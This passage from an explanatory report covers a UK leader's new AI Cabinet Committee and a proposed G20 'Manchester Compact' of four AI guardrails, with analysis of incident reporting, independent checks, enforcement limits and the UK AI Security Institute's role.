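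On the same day he announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. He also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and to seek an agreement that he calls the Manchester Compact. It would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
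- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The letter gave Burnham a public reason for these plans, but it probably did not cause them. He had already committed to international standards in September, and he could hardly have designed a cabinet committee and a G20 agreement in a day. AISI's influence more likely came from its earlier private briefings, which outsiders cannot check.

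The second and third guardrails correspond to the gaps the committee identified in incident reporting and independent verification. None of the four clearly gives a government the power to halt a release, since the first does not specify who may intervene. In the UK, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours. The government would learn of more AI-assisted attacks, but the bill would not place a general duty on AI developers to disclose what their models do in tests.

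A G20 agreement would answer Reynolds's objection that one country cannot act alone, because the United States and China are both members. Both would have to consent, and the G20 cannot enforce what its members agree to. The most likely result is a set of shared standards that each government may or may not put into law.

AISI would help to write new international standards, and is due to publish details of them before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other governments. AISI could then shape rules that regulators in other countries enforce, though it would still have no power to enforce them in Britain.

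Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. If the growth rate that AISI estimated in February 2026 continued, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would increase almost sixfold in the year before that summit.
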